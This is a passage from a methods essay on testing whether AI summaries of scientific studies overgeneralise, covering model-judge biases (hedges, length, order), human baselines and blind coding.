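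Lin and Yeh haven't measured how many overclaims the system catches or how many of its warnings are false, so its agreement with human judges is unknown. Searching for suspicious phrases also can't be enough, because the checker needs information about who was in the study. One of Lin and Yeh's examples, "All patients with cancer should", is too broad if the study covered only one type of breast cancer. A checker given only the conclusion of the dulaglutide abstract could wrongly report that the trial didn't measure safety.

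For now, the warning signs are probably most useful as a checklist for human coders. A model could draft the feature sheet if it had to quote the limit from both texts, so that a person could check each answer quickly. Nobody has tested this on research summaries.

### Biases of models that judge text

A model used as a judge may have biases that distort the results, and the most worrying here is a bias against hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) took answers to 2,000 factual questions and added phrases that expressed doubt or confidence, without changing the facts. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form, but only 48% when they included a phrase such as "I'm not sure". The acceptance rate of the larger Llama-3-70B fell much less, from 95% to 92%.

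All five models tested as judges, including GPT-4o, were sensitive to these phrases, while human judges based their verdicts on whether the answer was correct. In comparisons between two models, adding phrases expressing doubt to the stronger model's answers switched more than 30% of the model judges' preferences to the weaker one's.

A judge with this bias could score a summary higher for leaving out "may". But these judges are old, and the larger ones were less affected. "I'm not sure" also expresses the answering model's own doubt, whereas "may" in a summary usually reports the authors' doubt. Testers can check a new judge by giving it pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they keep the authors' hedge, and counting how often it picks the one without it.

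The length and order of summaries also affect which one a model judge prefers. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and four models judge the results. When the judges chose a winner, they picked the longer summary 74% of the time, although the average difference was only about 14 words. After the researchers made the lengths nearly equal, the figure fell to 57%.

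The order of the summaries then became the main problem. Swapping the two summaries reversed the verdict for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt.

Zarei and colleagues reduced this by having judges assess four qualities separately, write an analysis first and answer "equal" if they saw no difference. Adding the analysis and the "equal" option to the separate assessments cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But the judges then answered "equal" in both orders for 51% to 67% of the comparisons. In a test of scope, a judge that answers "equal" in both orders might be consistent only because it overlooks the difference between "adults" and "adults with obesity".

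Even with these measures, the choice of the more informative summary depended on the order of the summaries in about 43% of comparisons, compared with 4% for fluency. Informativeness is the quality closest to whether a summary kept the important limits. The judges also agreed only modestly on the overall winner (kappa 0.29 to 0.52), and the study had no human ratings to show which judge was right.

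To score scope, a model judge should answer a narrow question, such as "Which claim covers more people?", rather than say which summary is better. It should see each pair of claims in both orders. Testers should then compare its answers with human coding for each feature, and have people score any feature where agreement is low.

### A fair comparison

The test should also compare the models' rates with a human baseline, because shortening a text may make some broadening hard to avoid. The fairest baseline would come from people given the same text, word limit and description of the reader as the models. The 2025 study only partly matched the models' task to the experts'. For full articles, the researchers adapted the simple prompt so that the models' summaries would have a title, as the expert summaries did.

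A test of very short summaries could use the collection from *Not too long do read*, which pairs more than 35,000 abstracts, mostly from leading biology and medical journals, with short summaries that researchers wrote for annotated bibliographies. But many of the papers are highly cited, and a researcher who summarises one years later may use broader wording because they know that other studies have confirmed it. New summaries by people who have seen only the abstract would cost more but make a cleaner comparison.

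Telling models how long to make their summaries is not enough to match the lengths. When Zarei and colleagues asked for a certain length, between 7% and 60% of first drafts, depending on the model, came within 10% of the target. They then checked each draft with a word counter and had the model revise it until it fitted, which worked for 796 of 800 summaries. In a test of scope, such revisions could remove a dose or an age limit, so testers should also code a sample of the first drafts.

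A test should report results for each prompt in a separate column, because an average across prompts would hide that the accuracy prompt raised DeepSeek's broadening rate and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

Testers should also run each prompt several times on every source. Peters and Chin-Yee retested some models and found no significant change in the overall results, but the average can stay stable even when results for individual abstracts vary a lot. ChatGPT-4o's rate of 60% could mean that it always broadens the same 48 abstracts, or that it has a 60% chance of broadening any of the 80. If the same abstracts fail every time, researchers can look for what they have in common. If different abstracts fail on each run, a user could generate several summaries and check any claim whose scope varies between them.

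Finally, coders shouldn't know which text is the source. Researchers could extend the 2025 study's blind check of 100 texts to every pair. They would remove headings and formatting, label the two claims A and B at random, and ask coders which is broader on each feature. Some coders will still recognise a model's style, but they would find it harder to favour the answer they expect.

The testers should report agreement separately for each feature, because high agreement on tense could hide frequent disagreement about whether "treatment option" counts as a recommendation.
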